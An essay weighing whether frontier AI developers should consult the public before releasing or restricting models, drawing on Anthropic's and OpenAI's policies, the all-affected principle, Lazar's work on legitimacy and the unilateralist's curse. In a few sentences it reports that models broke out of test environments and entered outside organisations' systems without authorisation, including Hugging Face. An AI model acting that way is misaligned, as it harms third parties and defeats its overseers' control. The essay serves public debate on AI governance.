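# Should AI developers consult the public before safety-motivated decisions to release or restrict a model?

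## What decisions are at issue, and who makes them now?

The developer of an AI model, meaning the company that trains it and controls access to it, decides whether to offer it to everyone, sell it to a few chosen customers, weaken it first or keep it back. Developers have often given safety as their reason for these decisions, at least since 2019, when OpenAI (now best known for ChatGPT) at first held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2. The hardest decisions today concern frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, the company's Astra model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

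Releasing a model can hurt people who never use it. Withholding it can too, for instance if a hospital's patients are harmed by a software flaw that the model would have caught. So the public has a stake in the decision, but at present it has almost no part in making it.

### The options

Between full release and no release there are several intermediate choices, and each spreads the benefits and the risks differently.

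| What the developer does | Who gains | Who bears the risk or loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Full release**: lets anyone use the model, or download its weights (the numbers that make it up) | Users, and the developer through sales | Anyone whom misuse or malfunction harms; nobody can recall downloaded weights |
| **Staged release**: releases in steps, by size, capability or group of users, while watching for harm | People whom an early-found fault would have hurt | Early users, who serve as the test, and later ones, who wait |
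| **Restricted access**: admits only users it has chosen or vetted | The chosen users and those they protect | Everyone left out, including the chosen users' competitors |
| **Visible limits**: blocks some tasks and lets the user see the block | Possible victims of misuse | Honest users with a good reason for the blocked task |
| **Hidden safeguard**: limits the model without showing the user when the limit applies | Possible victims, since attackers find the limit harder to probe | Honest users, who may rely on a worse answer without knowing it |
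| **Delay**: releases later | People whom the extra safety work protects; rivals | Would-be users; the developer, in lost sales |
| **Cancellation**: never releases the model | People whom it would have harmed | Would-be users; the developer, in wasted investment |
| **Halting training**: stops building the model | Anyone exposed to an accident during development | The developer, and possibly everyone if a less careful rival takes the lead |

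Developers mix these, as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did in 2026 when it released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners. The company did the same with the next version, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a document that reports the models' tests, risks and safeguards. A biologist who runs into Fable's limits is therefore affected by two decisions, one about what is too dangerous for general use and one about who deserves an exception.

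Halting training is one of the decisions at issue because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI then paused about two weeks of the training meant to ready models for deployment and put its largest training run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the break-in and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. Letting staff use a model is also a kind of release decision, and outsiders usually hear of it late, if at all.

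### Safety as the stated reason

A decision to release, restrict, delay or withhold a model is safety-motivated if the company's stated main reason is to prevent harm. This definition uses the stated reason because outsiders can't see a company's motives, and a single decision can serve both safety and the business.

Restricting a model because it is too powerful also advertises its power. The education company DeepLearning.AI noted in *Behold Mythos!* that some observers saw Anthropic's emphasis on safety as an effort to persuade the market that it had the strongest technology. DeepLearning.AI itself thought the two-version release was reasonable while security teams caught up. Another limit made Fable 5 less useful to developers building technology that might compete with Anthropic's, which helps Anthropic whatever else the limit does. DeepLearning.AI was more worried by this limit, and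 thought the worry remained even if Anthropic told users when it applied.

Commercial pressure more often pushes towards release, since developers lose revenue when they delay a launch. So a developer's claim that a model is safe enough to sell deserves at least as much suspicion as a claim that a model is too dangerous to share.

### How Anthropic decides

The governing document is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Under this version, the main safety document is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all models publicly available at the time and some that only staff use. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a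 separate analysis of that model.

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then check it for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outside experts to comment too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any resulting plans for deployment or further development. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have decided.

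The two executives cannot decide alone in one situation. Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk on the world, but argue for going ahead because rivals' systems would impose most of that risk anyway. If this argument, which the company calls marginal risk analysis, plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. The research institute GovAI observed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports let Anthropic signal that it finds the industry's level of risk unacceptable even when it decides to proceed. Whether to proceed in this situation may be the most consequential decision the company could face, and both bodies that must approve the report are part of Anthropic's own governance.

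The Trust holds a special class of shares with no economic value, which entitle it to elect a growing part of Anthropic's seven-person board and eventually a majority (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees are independent of managers and investors, and they advise on major decisions. In October 2026 they were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. One seat was empty because its holder had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. The Trust has indirect power over an ordinary release, because it can change the board, which can change the chief executive. The trustees' independence from investors has some value, but it does not make them representatives of the public, which has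 no role in choosing them.

Outside reviewers can comment but do not take part in the decision. Anthropic must commission an external review of a report only when two conditions are met. The report must cover a model that either could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost or has dramatically sped up AI progress, and the public version must omit so much that a reader could not tell whether to agree with it. The Trust can ask for a review at other times, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers see a nearly complete text and may publish their disagreements. But they receive it up to a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, so a critical review could easily appear after the decision it criticises. The company says it will try to move the review earlier.

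Nearly all of this procedure applies to decisions to go ahead, and Anthropic needs to do much less to hold back. In April 2026 it clarified that it can pause development whenever it thinks fit, even when the policy does not require it. The best-known case of restraint is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. According to a footnote in the model's *System Card* (2026), the decision against general release did not stem from the policy's requirements. Anthropic does commit to delay in two scenarios. In the first, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. The company can also change these rules. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board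 approves them after consulting the Trust. This process has produced nine versions of the policy since September 2023.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI follows a similar procedure under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), which classes dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. The company does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

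OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews internal reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and judges how much risk remains. According to OpenAI, it then recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee is above leadership, and OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, described it as overseeing major model releases. A board can normally overrule the executives it employs, so this oversight may be enforceable. However, the committee is made up of the company's own directors, and the framework gives nobody outside the company a vote.

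It is harder to tell at OpenAI than at Anthropic how well the published procedure matches current practice. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff who assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026; OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In August the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems it was building. Two weeks later OpenAI was still using the framework, to class Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. OpenAI also wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. When that document came out in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

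### What makes these decisions unilateral

A unilateral decision is one that a developer can make without anyone else's agreement, even if it takes advice. By this definition, both companies decide unilaterally, within any limits the law sets. Government bodies and other outside groups tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic considered their results but did not need their consent. The Trust is harder to classify because its members are independent and their approval is sometimes necessary. But it exists and acts only within Anthropic's corporate structure, so its approval is better understood as an internal check than as the agreement of a second party.

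A developer controls its own model but not the overall danger, which also depends on what its competitors do. Anthropic says this is why it does not promise to follow the recommendations it makes for the whole industry. If one company paused while others continued, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace.

The same two executives sign off on two kinds of judgement. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, separate risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, which settles whether the risk is acceptable. Technical staff have an obvious claim to do the analysis, although Ziosi and colleagues note that even there the science is far from settled. Technical staff have a weaker claim to do the evaluation. An Anthropic Risk Report has to explain whether the benefits of the company's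 models justify their risks, and a biosecurity specialist has no special training in how much danger other people should accept in exchange for faster drug research.

### Informing, consulting, seeking approval and answering for it

Calls to "involve the public" can mean different things, including informing people and consulting them. Suppose a developer plans to give a model with strong hacking skills to twenty banks and nobody else. If it publishes the plan and the test results, it has informed the public. Public consultation means any organised way of asking members of the public for their views before a decision, whether or not those views are binding. The developer would therefore be consulting the public if it put the plan to a representative panel of citizens, even if it then went ahead against the panel's advice.

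Approval, or authorization, is stronger because the developer may not act without permission from those entitled to give it. If the panel, a parliament or a regulator has to agree before the banks receive the model, a refusal ends the plan. Accountability comes afterwards, when the developer has to explain its actions to people who can impose consequences if the explanation is poor.

A developer can do any one of these without the others. It might consult widely and never report what it did with the answers, or consult nobody and later face a court. At present the public mostly gets information. Anthropic's policy provides for published reports and expert comment but not for consulting the general public before a decision, and the outsiders OpenAI's framework mentions are subject-matter experts. The public also gets some accounting afterwards. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026),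 which includes a commentary by the Trust, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". A published account is a start on accountability. Its readers can switch to another company or complain to their representatives, but they cannot reverse a release or remove the people who ordered it.

Legitimacy, which underlies these questions, has two senses. Normative legitimacy is the right to make a decision for others, and descriptive legitimacy is their acceptance that one has that right. Suppose that after a storm a man in a reflective vest closes a street because he thinks a tree is about to fall. He has no official position, but drivers assume he does and turn back, so he has descriptive legitimacy without the normative kind. The council's highways officer, who does have the power to close the street, then takes over in an ordinary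 coat, and drivers ignore her. She has only normative legitimacy. Whether the man was right about the tree is a separate question from whether he had the right to close the street. A developer that withholds a dangerous model might be like him, or it might be more like a landowner who shuts her own gate and needs nobody's permission.

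## Why would a company's safety decision need the public's authority?

A landowner who shuts her own gate needs no permission from the neighbours. If she burns stubble on a windy day, they can fairly point out that the field is hers but the smoke is not. People who want public authority behind decisions about frontier models think these decisions are more like the fire than the gate. Their argument has four premises:

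1. The decision exposes people outside the company to serious risks or losses.
2. People whom a decision affects in this way have a claim to a say in it.
3. The decision depends on values as well as facts, so technical skill can't settle it.
4. The company stands to gain or lose by the answer.

If all four premises are true, a developer should not settle the matter alone, even if it means well and happens to choose correctly. The AI researcher William Saunders's principle of seeking broad authority is one version of this conclusion. But "a say" could mean much less than a vote, and some of the premises support only part of the conclusion.

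### Risks that outsiders never accepted

Subscribers to a model at least click to accept its terms, but it can also harm people who have agreed to nothing, such as a patient whose medical records a thief steals with its help. Outsiders can bear such risks even before a model is released. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts. It found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered the working systems of real organisations without authorisation. At OpenAI, engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

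Imposing a risk on strangers is not wrong in itself. Every driver does it, and nobody could drive if every pedestrian had to consent. But a public authority sets the speed limit, and so decides how much danger drivers may cause for the sake of getting around. Frontier developers largely set their own limits, so the premise about risk supports a demand that someone else set them, which is a weaker demand than asking everyone exposed to the risk.

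A well-meant decision to hold back a model can also leave outsiders worse off. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, describe an example from philanthropy. The Gates Foundation put about $100 million into AIDS treatment and care in Botswana, and AIDS deaths fell significantly, but infant mortality grew and maternal mortality spiked. Some critics argue that the foundation's better-paid AIDS work drew health workers away from primary care. The people who may have been harmed had little chance to influence the plan. Similarly, a developer that gives only banks a model that finds software flaws might protect the banks but push attackers toward less secure targets, such as hospitals.

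### Who counts as affected

The argument that the public should have a say comes from what political theorists call the all-affected principle: everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's legal code. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whose modern formulation is the best known, applied it to governments, but many writers in Fung and Gray's collection extend it to companies, charities and even individuals. Fung and Gray's opening example is a billionaire in Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* who fires sulphur into the sky from Texas to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, but people outside the United States have no democratic way to stop him. A model that a company releases in California can affect people in other countries just as easily.

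The principle is hard to apply because the outcome of a decision often determines whom it affects. Suppose a developer has a model that finds software flaws. Releasing it may harm people whom criminals then attack, while withholding it may harm people whose software has flaws that nobody finds in time. The developer can't consult only the affected people, because it won't know who they are until it has decided.

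The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded from this difficulty that the ideal would be to give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world" (quoted in Lagerspetz, 2015, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*). Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, restates the principle to include anyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. He accepts that a worldwide electorate may be politically impossible. Future generations also have interests at stake, but they cannot vote.

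Lagerspetz objects that people adopted the principle to draw the boundaries of an electorate, but Goodin's version sets no boundaries. One country's voters are not necessarily the next best choice just because the whole world can't vote. A developer that will sell a model worldwide therefore needs some other reason to poll only Americans. Lagerspetz also worries about including too many people. Goodin thinks this is harmless, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. But real voters have prejudices and mistaken ideas about their interests, so a million people with little at stake can outvote a thousand with a great deal at stake. In a vote on a biology model, the thousand might be patients waiting for a treatment.

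The word "affected" also covers too much. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that appeals to the principle don't specify well enough what is wrong with being affected. A new bakery can badly hurt the old one across the street, but the old baker gets no vote on whether it opens. People have a stronger claim to a say when someone else's choice exposes them to serious harm that they can't easily avoid. This narrower principle clearly covers the victims of a cyberattack, but it gives a weaker claim to a start-up that can't get the newest model.

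People can also have influence without a vote. Fung and Gray mention a right to speak at a public meeting, representation by a union, and rules that make decision-makers review the effects of their choices on others. On the most modest reading, the principle is only that someone should investigate when a decision harms people who had no influence over it. The political theorist Anna Stilz, who criticises the principle in their collection, points out that a minority can have a vote and still be unable to defend its interests. She adds that churches, universities and corporations can govern themselves legitimately without being directly democratic. This second argument is a good defence of how a company picks its chief executive, but it is weaker when the company's choices put other people in danger.

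### What experts can settle

Most people have no informed opinion about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and polling them would not give them one. Developers see the relevant evidence before anyone else. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) concedes that a developer may notice a jump in a model's ability, or signs of misuse, that none of its business customers could reliably observe in time. It therefore calls strong developer authority over release and access "not only defensible but often necessary".

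This is probably the best argument for leaving the decision with the company, but it has two limits. First, the paper compares developers with the businesses that deploy their models. It shows that a developer can spot danger earlier than a bank can, which gives the developer no special claim to decide whether the danger is acceptable. Second, the paper suggests only that a developer may deserve an emergency veto. Being allowed to stop a model in an emergency does not give a developer the right to release one because it judges the risk acceptable.

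Suppose a model would bring a vaccine forward by a year but also add a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious outbreak. Two biologists could agree on both figures and still disagree about releasing the model. Ziosi and colleagues see an open problem in how developers could apply their criteria for acceptable risk more consistently, so that outsiders can compare them.

Facts and values don't divide cleanly between experts and the public, though. Experts make value judgements when they choose which harms to test for and how much evidence is enough, and the public can't apply its values to a model without knowing what the model does. The expertise objection therefore rules out a quick vote by uninformed people, but it is a much weaker objection to a process in which specialists explain the risks and other people help decide what level is tolerable.

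### The company's stake in the answer

Developers judge their own products under heavy financial pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news outlet *The Information* that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, while preparing to list its shares. In September, the leaders of the largest AI companies said publicly that the technology was advancing too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A company in that position might want to be careful and still find reasons to think its next model is safe enough.

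The conflict of interest means the company shouldn't be the only judge, but it doesn't establish that the public should judge instead. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the situation to football, where players don't call their own fouls. Football gives that job to a referee rather than the crowd. The outside checker they have in mind would not be paid by the company or answer to it, and would eventually have the power to stop a project. Governments and the public have conflicts of interest too. Governments depend on the companies they regulate, and a national public enjoys cheap, powerful tools while people abroad bear some of the risk.

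Customers and courts already give companies a financial reason to care about safety, because customers can leave and victims can sue if a release goes badly. This works reasonably well when a chatbot gives its own users bad advice, but less well when the victim was never a customer and so has no business to take elsewhere. Courts usually act after the damage is done, and a victim may be unable to show which model an attacker used. A very large disaster could also cost more than the company is worth, so its owners would not bear the full loss, even though they would have kept the full profit if nothing had gone wrong.

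A better version of the reply points to legislatures and regulators, which already act for the public. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) argues that wider public participation in AI decisions overlaps with existing governance, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, and does not meet any real demand for legitimacy. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) answer eight sceptical arguments that they think look plausible but rest on misconceptions. Whether consultation overlaps with existing governance depends on what public bodies can do. If a regulator had to approve each release, asking the public again might well be redundant. At present, release is largely up to the developer, so consultation would duplicate little.

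### When private power needs justification

Few people think a supermarket needs a public mandate to change its opening hours, even though the change affects strangers. *Automatic Authorities*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), offers a way to tell when a decision does need one. An agent has power over others if it can significantly affect their interests, options, beliefs or desires. This power matters more when its effects or the risks it creates are severe, when it reaches more of a person's life, and when one decision-maker holds it over many people. The supermarket has little of this power by any of these measures, while the executives who release a frontier model may have a lot.

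Lazar argues that good results are not enough to justify such power. The people who hold it must also have a right to it and follow proper procedures. His example is the smartphone software for tracing contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic. A central record of who had met whom could have helped health officials trace infections, but it would have reduced privacy. Apple and Google controlled the phones, and they chose a decentralised system that could not add to the officials' own tracing. Without judging whether they struck the right balance, Lazar objects that two companies decided for everyone how to weigh privacy against public health, a decision that belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

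Lazar argues that who makes a decision matters even when the decision is right, because people are not equals, and do not govern themselves, if someone they can't hold to account sets the terms on which they live. His earlier *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) adds the practical reason that people who hold power illegitimately are unlikely to use it wisely in the long run. He makes an exception for emergencies, in which unaccountable power may be the only way to meet a grave and urgent threat. But he thinks such exceptions should be rare, and that they don't apply if the decision-maker could reasonably get proper authority.

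Lazar's requirements are strictest for governing, which *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) defines as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community. In his view, the authority to govern has to come from the community itself through democratic procedures. He criticizes the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but its authority comes from Facebook's decision to create it. One could make the same criticism of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

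A developer that decides what millions of users may ask, and enforces the rules automatically, seems to govern them, especially if a hidden safeguard leaves them unaware of a rule they might contest. Launching or shelving a model is less clearly governing, because it does not set rules in the same way. Lazar's complaint that AI companies settle safety questions "unilaterally and intransparently" is about how they train models to behave. His theory therefore fits rules of use and access best, and the case for public authority over release has to rest mainly on the risks.

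Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, wrote *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* in response to Anthropic's policy of silently weakening some of its model's answers when users seemed to be training rival systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after protests. Konwinski objects mainly to the company making the decision on its own: "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make." He accepts that powerful AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that many of the people who run the leading companies are thoughtful, but he argues that their good intentions do not amount to a system of government.

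The charge is strongest against the secrecy, because users who don't know about a limit can neither object nor go elsewhere. It is weaker as a claim that Anthropic may not choose what to sell. Konwinski's proposed remedy is a well-funded research commons where independent scientists could work at the frontier without a company's permission. This would spread power among more researchers, and he expects them to catch more mistakes, but most people would have no more say over a model from the commons than over one from Anthropic.

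### Declining to sell and choosing to release

Anthropic could reply to Konwinski that a company may decline to sell its own product. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick offers a principled basis for this reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he thought a society may enforce only an "ethics of respect" made up of negative rights, which are rights against interference. A company that keeps a model on its own servers doesn't interfere with anyone. Lazar also allows for this reply, noting that when someone acts within a domain that is properly theirs alone, who may decide and how are trivial questions, because the owner may decide however she likes.

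The reply defends withholding a model much better than releasing one. A developer that withholds a model usually just fails to provide a benefit that nobody was entitled to. Releasing it creates a new danger for people who did not ask for it, for example by making it easier for criminals to break into their computers. A libertarian who takes negative rights seriously should worry about that, even though the criminals carry most of the blame, because owning something does not include a right to do whatever one likes to other people with it.

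The asymmetry shrinks in some cases. A developer that withdraws a model hospitals have come to rely on does more than decline a sale. One that gives a powerful model to twenty chosen firms has helped them against their competitors and decided whose systems get protection first. If only one company can supply something that would prevent many deaths, its property right also looks less decisive, as the right to a private well does in a drought.

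Withholding a model is also easier to reverse than releasing it. A developer can release a model next month, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. This favours caution when the evidence is unclear, although any deaths the model would have prevented during the delay are also irreversible. On the whole, the argument from imposed risk makes a good case for outside authority over dangerous releases, a weaker one for authority over restricted access, and the weakest for authority over plain refusals to sell.

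### The unilateralist's curse

Letting each developer decide alone can be risky even if all of them are careful and unselfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best and can each take an action that affects everyone, but may misjudge its value. If one person's go-ahead is enough, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking a few would do little harm. Many others could have imported rabbits, but only one person had to think it was safe.

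Suppose five developers can each build a model whose release would do more harm than good. Each studies the evidence independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release acceptable. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases the model. For *N* developers who each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten developers, it rises to 65%. This counts against Konwinski's plan to bring more people to the frontier, unless the newcomers catch enough mistakes to offset the added risk.

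Now suppose a release requires at least three of the five developers to agree. A harmful release would then happen only if three or more made the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. The table compares four rules and also shows the opposite error, in which the release would be beneficial and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial release is blocked |
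|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| One developer decides for all five | 10% | 10% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

The last row shows the reverse of the curse, which Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling. If everyone must cooperate, the most pessimistic member decides. An agreement to pause development would have the same weakness if it needed every developer to join. If the pause were a good idea and each of the five developers had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the agreement would fail 41% of the time. Requiring more approvals for a release has a similar drawback. If a developer, a regulator and a public panel can each veto a release, they will block more good releases as well as more bad ones.

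A company that withholds a dangerous model often achieves less than it seems to, because another developer may release a similar one. If five developers each have an independent 80% chance of withholding such a model, there is a 67% chance that at least one will release it. Withholding may still give people time to repair their systems, which helps most when the company's rivals are far behind. But a large lead also makes the company's mistakes matter more, because if it wrongly withholds a model, nobody else can release a similar one.

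These figures depend on the developers' errors being independent, but the companies use similar methods and hire from the same pool of people, so they may well make the same mistakes. If their judgements always matched, the risk of a harmful release would be 10% whether one developer could release the model alone or three had to agree. Shared errors would therefore make the curse milder, with a risk below 41%, and voting would reduce that risk by less.

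Developers can also allow for the unilateralist's curse without holding a vote. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a lone agent should act whenever it estimates that the benefits exceed the harms. With four agents, each should act only if its estimate of the net benefit is larger than the typical size of its own errors. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that rational agents can correct for the curse in this way, against readers who take it to be a flaw in collective action that afflicts all agents. Executives under commercial pressure may not make the correction.

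Going along with the group also has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his peers with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them was wrong, and he would have kept quiet if he had deferred to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, whose title states its thesis, observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may simply remember the successful mavericks better. They also suggest that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders.

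The unilateralist's curse gives developers a good reason to pool their judgement, by sharing evidence, deferring to a common body or voting, but no particular reason to include the public. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule under which the tallest person able to act decides for everyone. The rule removes the curse because people can no longer each act alone, even though being tall gives nobody the right to decide.

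Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the decision should involve those able to act, those competent to judge or everyone whom the action would affect. A vote among those able to act could be skewed, because people who thought the technology was a bad idea may never have learned to build it. They also imagine three agents who can launch a project, two of whom favour it, while almost all of the millions it would affect think it harmful. Counting the millions, which might seem morally better, again applies the all-affected principle, with all its difficulties, and the numbers add no support to that principle.

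Adding voters improves the answer only if they are right more often than not and don't all make the same mistake. If five people each independently have a 40% chance of judging a release correctly, the majority will be right only about 32% of the time. A panel of citizens who had questioned the model's testers would probably do better than one that had only read the headlines.

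## What could "defensible to the public" mean?

"Defensible to the public" has at least six readings, and a decision can satisfy some of them and fail others. A developer that uses the phrase could mean defensible to the millions of people who have only read the headlines, or to a panel of citizens who have questioned the model's testers, and these two groups may disagree. The developer could also mean that the public would have no good reason to object, whatever people actually think, or that the decision will turn out well.

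### An invented case

In an invented case, a developer has trained a model that finds security flaws in the software hospitals use to store records and run drug pumps. Attackers could use the model too, so for six months the developer gives it only to 40 firms of its own choosing, mostly security companies and large makers of hospital software. About half were already its customers. The developer announces the restriction and gives safety as the reason, but doesn't publish how it chose the firms, and other firms can't apply.

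Before the launch, a polling organisation describes the plan to a representative sample of 500 people, and 62% support it. The same people then spend a weekend reading balanced briefings, questioning security experts and hospital managers, and talking in small groups. They learn that many small rural hospitals buy their software from firms outside the 40. Support falls to 48%, with 40% opposed and 12% unsure.

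| "Defensible" means that | Verdict on the hospital plan |
|---|---|
| A majority approves now | Defensible, with 62% in favour |
| A representative sample would approve after information and discussion | Not shown, with 48% in favour |
| Nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind the plan, or the plan rests on reasons that people with different values could accept | The restriction passes, but the unexplained choice of firms does not |
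| The developer could still pursue the policy if everyone knew it and the reasons for it | Depends on how the developer really chose the firms |
| The developer followed a fair procedure, with published reasons and a right of appeal | Not defensible |
| The plan looks right in hindsight | Nobody knows yet |

The verdicts differ because a developer can improve opinions, reasons, procedures or results without changing the other three. A good advertising campaign might raise support to 70% without protecting any more hospitals. Publishing the criteria and letting other firms apply would make the procedure fairer even if support stayed at 48%.

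### A majority approves

On the simplest reading, a decision is defensible to the public if a majority agrees with it. This reading draws on the view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* attributes to some philosophers, that political legitimacy requires the actual or implied consent of the governed. Large groups almost never agree unanimously, so democracies settle for majorities. Kenneth May also gave a mathematical argument for majority rule. He proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, it is the only method that always gives a result (even if a tie), treats all voters alike, favours neither option and lets one changed vote break a tie.

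The hospital plan passes easily at 62%, but Lagerspetz's worry about voters with little at stake applies here. If one patient in twenty depends on a hospital whose software none of the 40 firms will check, the other nineteen can approve the plan and lose nothing. Democracies address this by giving people rights that an ordinary majority can't vote away, and a developer could copy them by promising never to leave a minority badly exposed, however popular the plan. That is a sensible fix, but the developer would then be relying partly on the promise, and not only on majority support, to defend the decision.

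### A sample would approve after discussion

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what people would think about an issue if they had good information and time to discuss it. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) draws on Fishkin's work to argue that people who have time, materials and a structured chance to learn can form more considered judgements and become more willing to accept hard trade-offs. AI companies have also used deliberative polls.

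In the hospital case, the weekend made people less willing to accept the trade-off. The 14-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that informed support is below half, because a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 44% to 52%. A developer that needed majority support could honestly say only that it had not shown it.

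It is also unclear why 500 people should speak for millions who never attended. If the developer dropped the plan because of the 48%, it would be acting against what most people think because of an estimate of what they would think if they had attended. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026) point out in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* that members of such panels have much weaker incentives than elected officials to answer to everyone else, and that most of the public never hears about the panels. Sponsors can also frame the discussion to suit themselves, which is a worry when the sponsor is the company selling the model.

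People can also choose badly after a consultation. When Oregon consulted the public in the late 1980s about which treatments its Medicaid programme should cover, the participants ranked vasectomies above hip replacements. Hutton Ferris and Kniess say that nobody yet has evidence that citizens' assemblies reliably improve decisions.

A panel may still be useful for the reasons its members raise. Hutton Ferris and Kniess imagine a few members of an assembly who insist on limousines to take them to dialysis. Officials refuse, but they look into ordinary taxis and find they would cost less than the ambulances already in use. The weekend in the hospital case similarly drew attention to the rural hospitals, and the developer could act on that whether support was 48% or 84%. However, Hutton Ferris and Kniess think that for many questions officials would learn more from the people a policy affects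 than from a random sample. Twenty rural hospital managers could probably have pointed out the gap in an afternoon.

### Nobody could reasonably reject the principle

Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it violates any set of general principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that we test a principle by comparing the objections individuals could make to it with those other individuals could make to the alternatives. If a principle burdens me, but every alternative would burden somebody else more heavily, I can't reasonably reject it. Objections generally don't add up across people, so a thousand minor objections don't outweigh one grave one.

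The hospital developer could have acted on at least four principles:

- Release such a model to everyone. Patients anywhere could object that attackers would have it before hospitals had repaired their software.
- Give it to nobody. Patients could object that the flaws would stay open until an attacker found them by other means.
- Give it to firms of the developer's choosing. A patient at a rural hospital could object that hers was left exposed and that nobody had told her why.
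- Give it to firms chosen by a published measure of how many patients they can protect, and let others apply. The developer could object to the extra paperwork.

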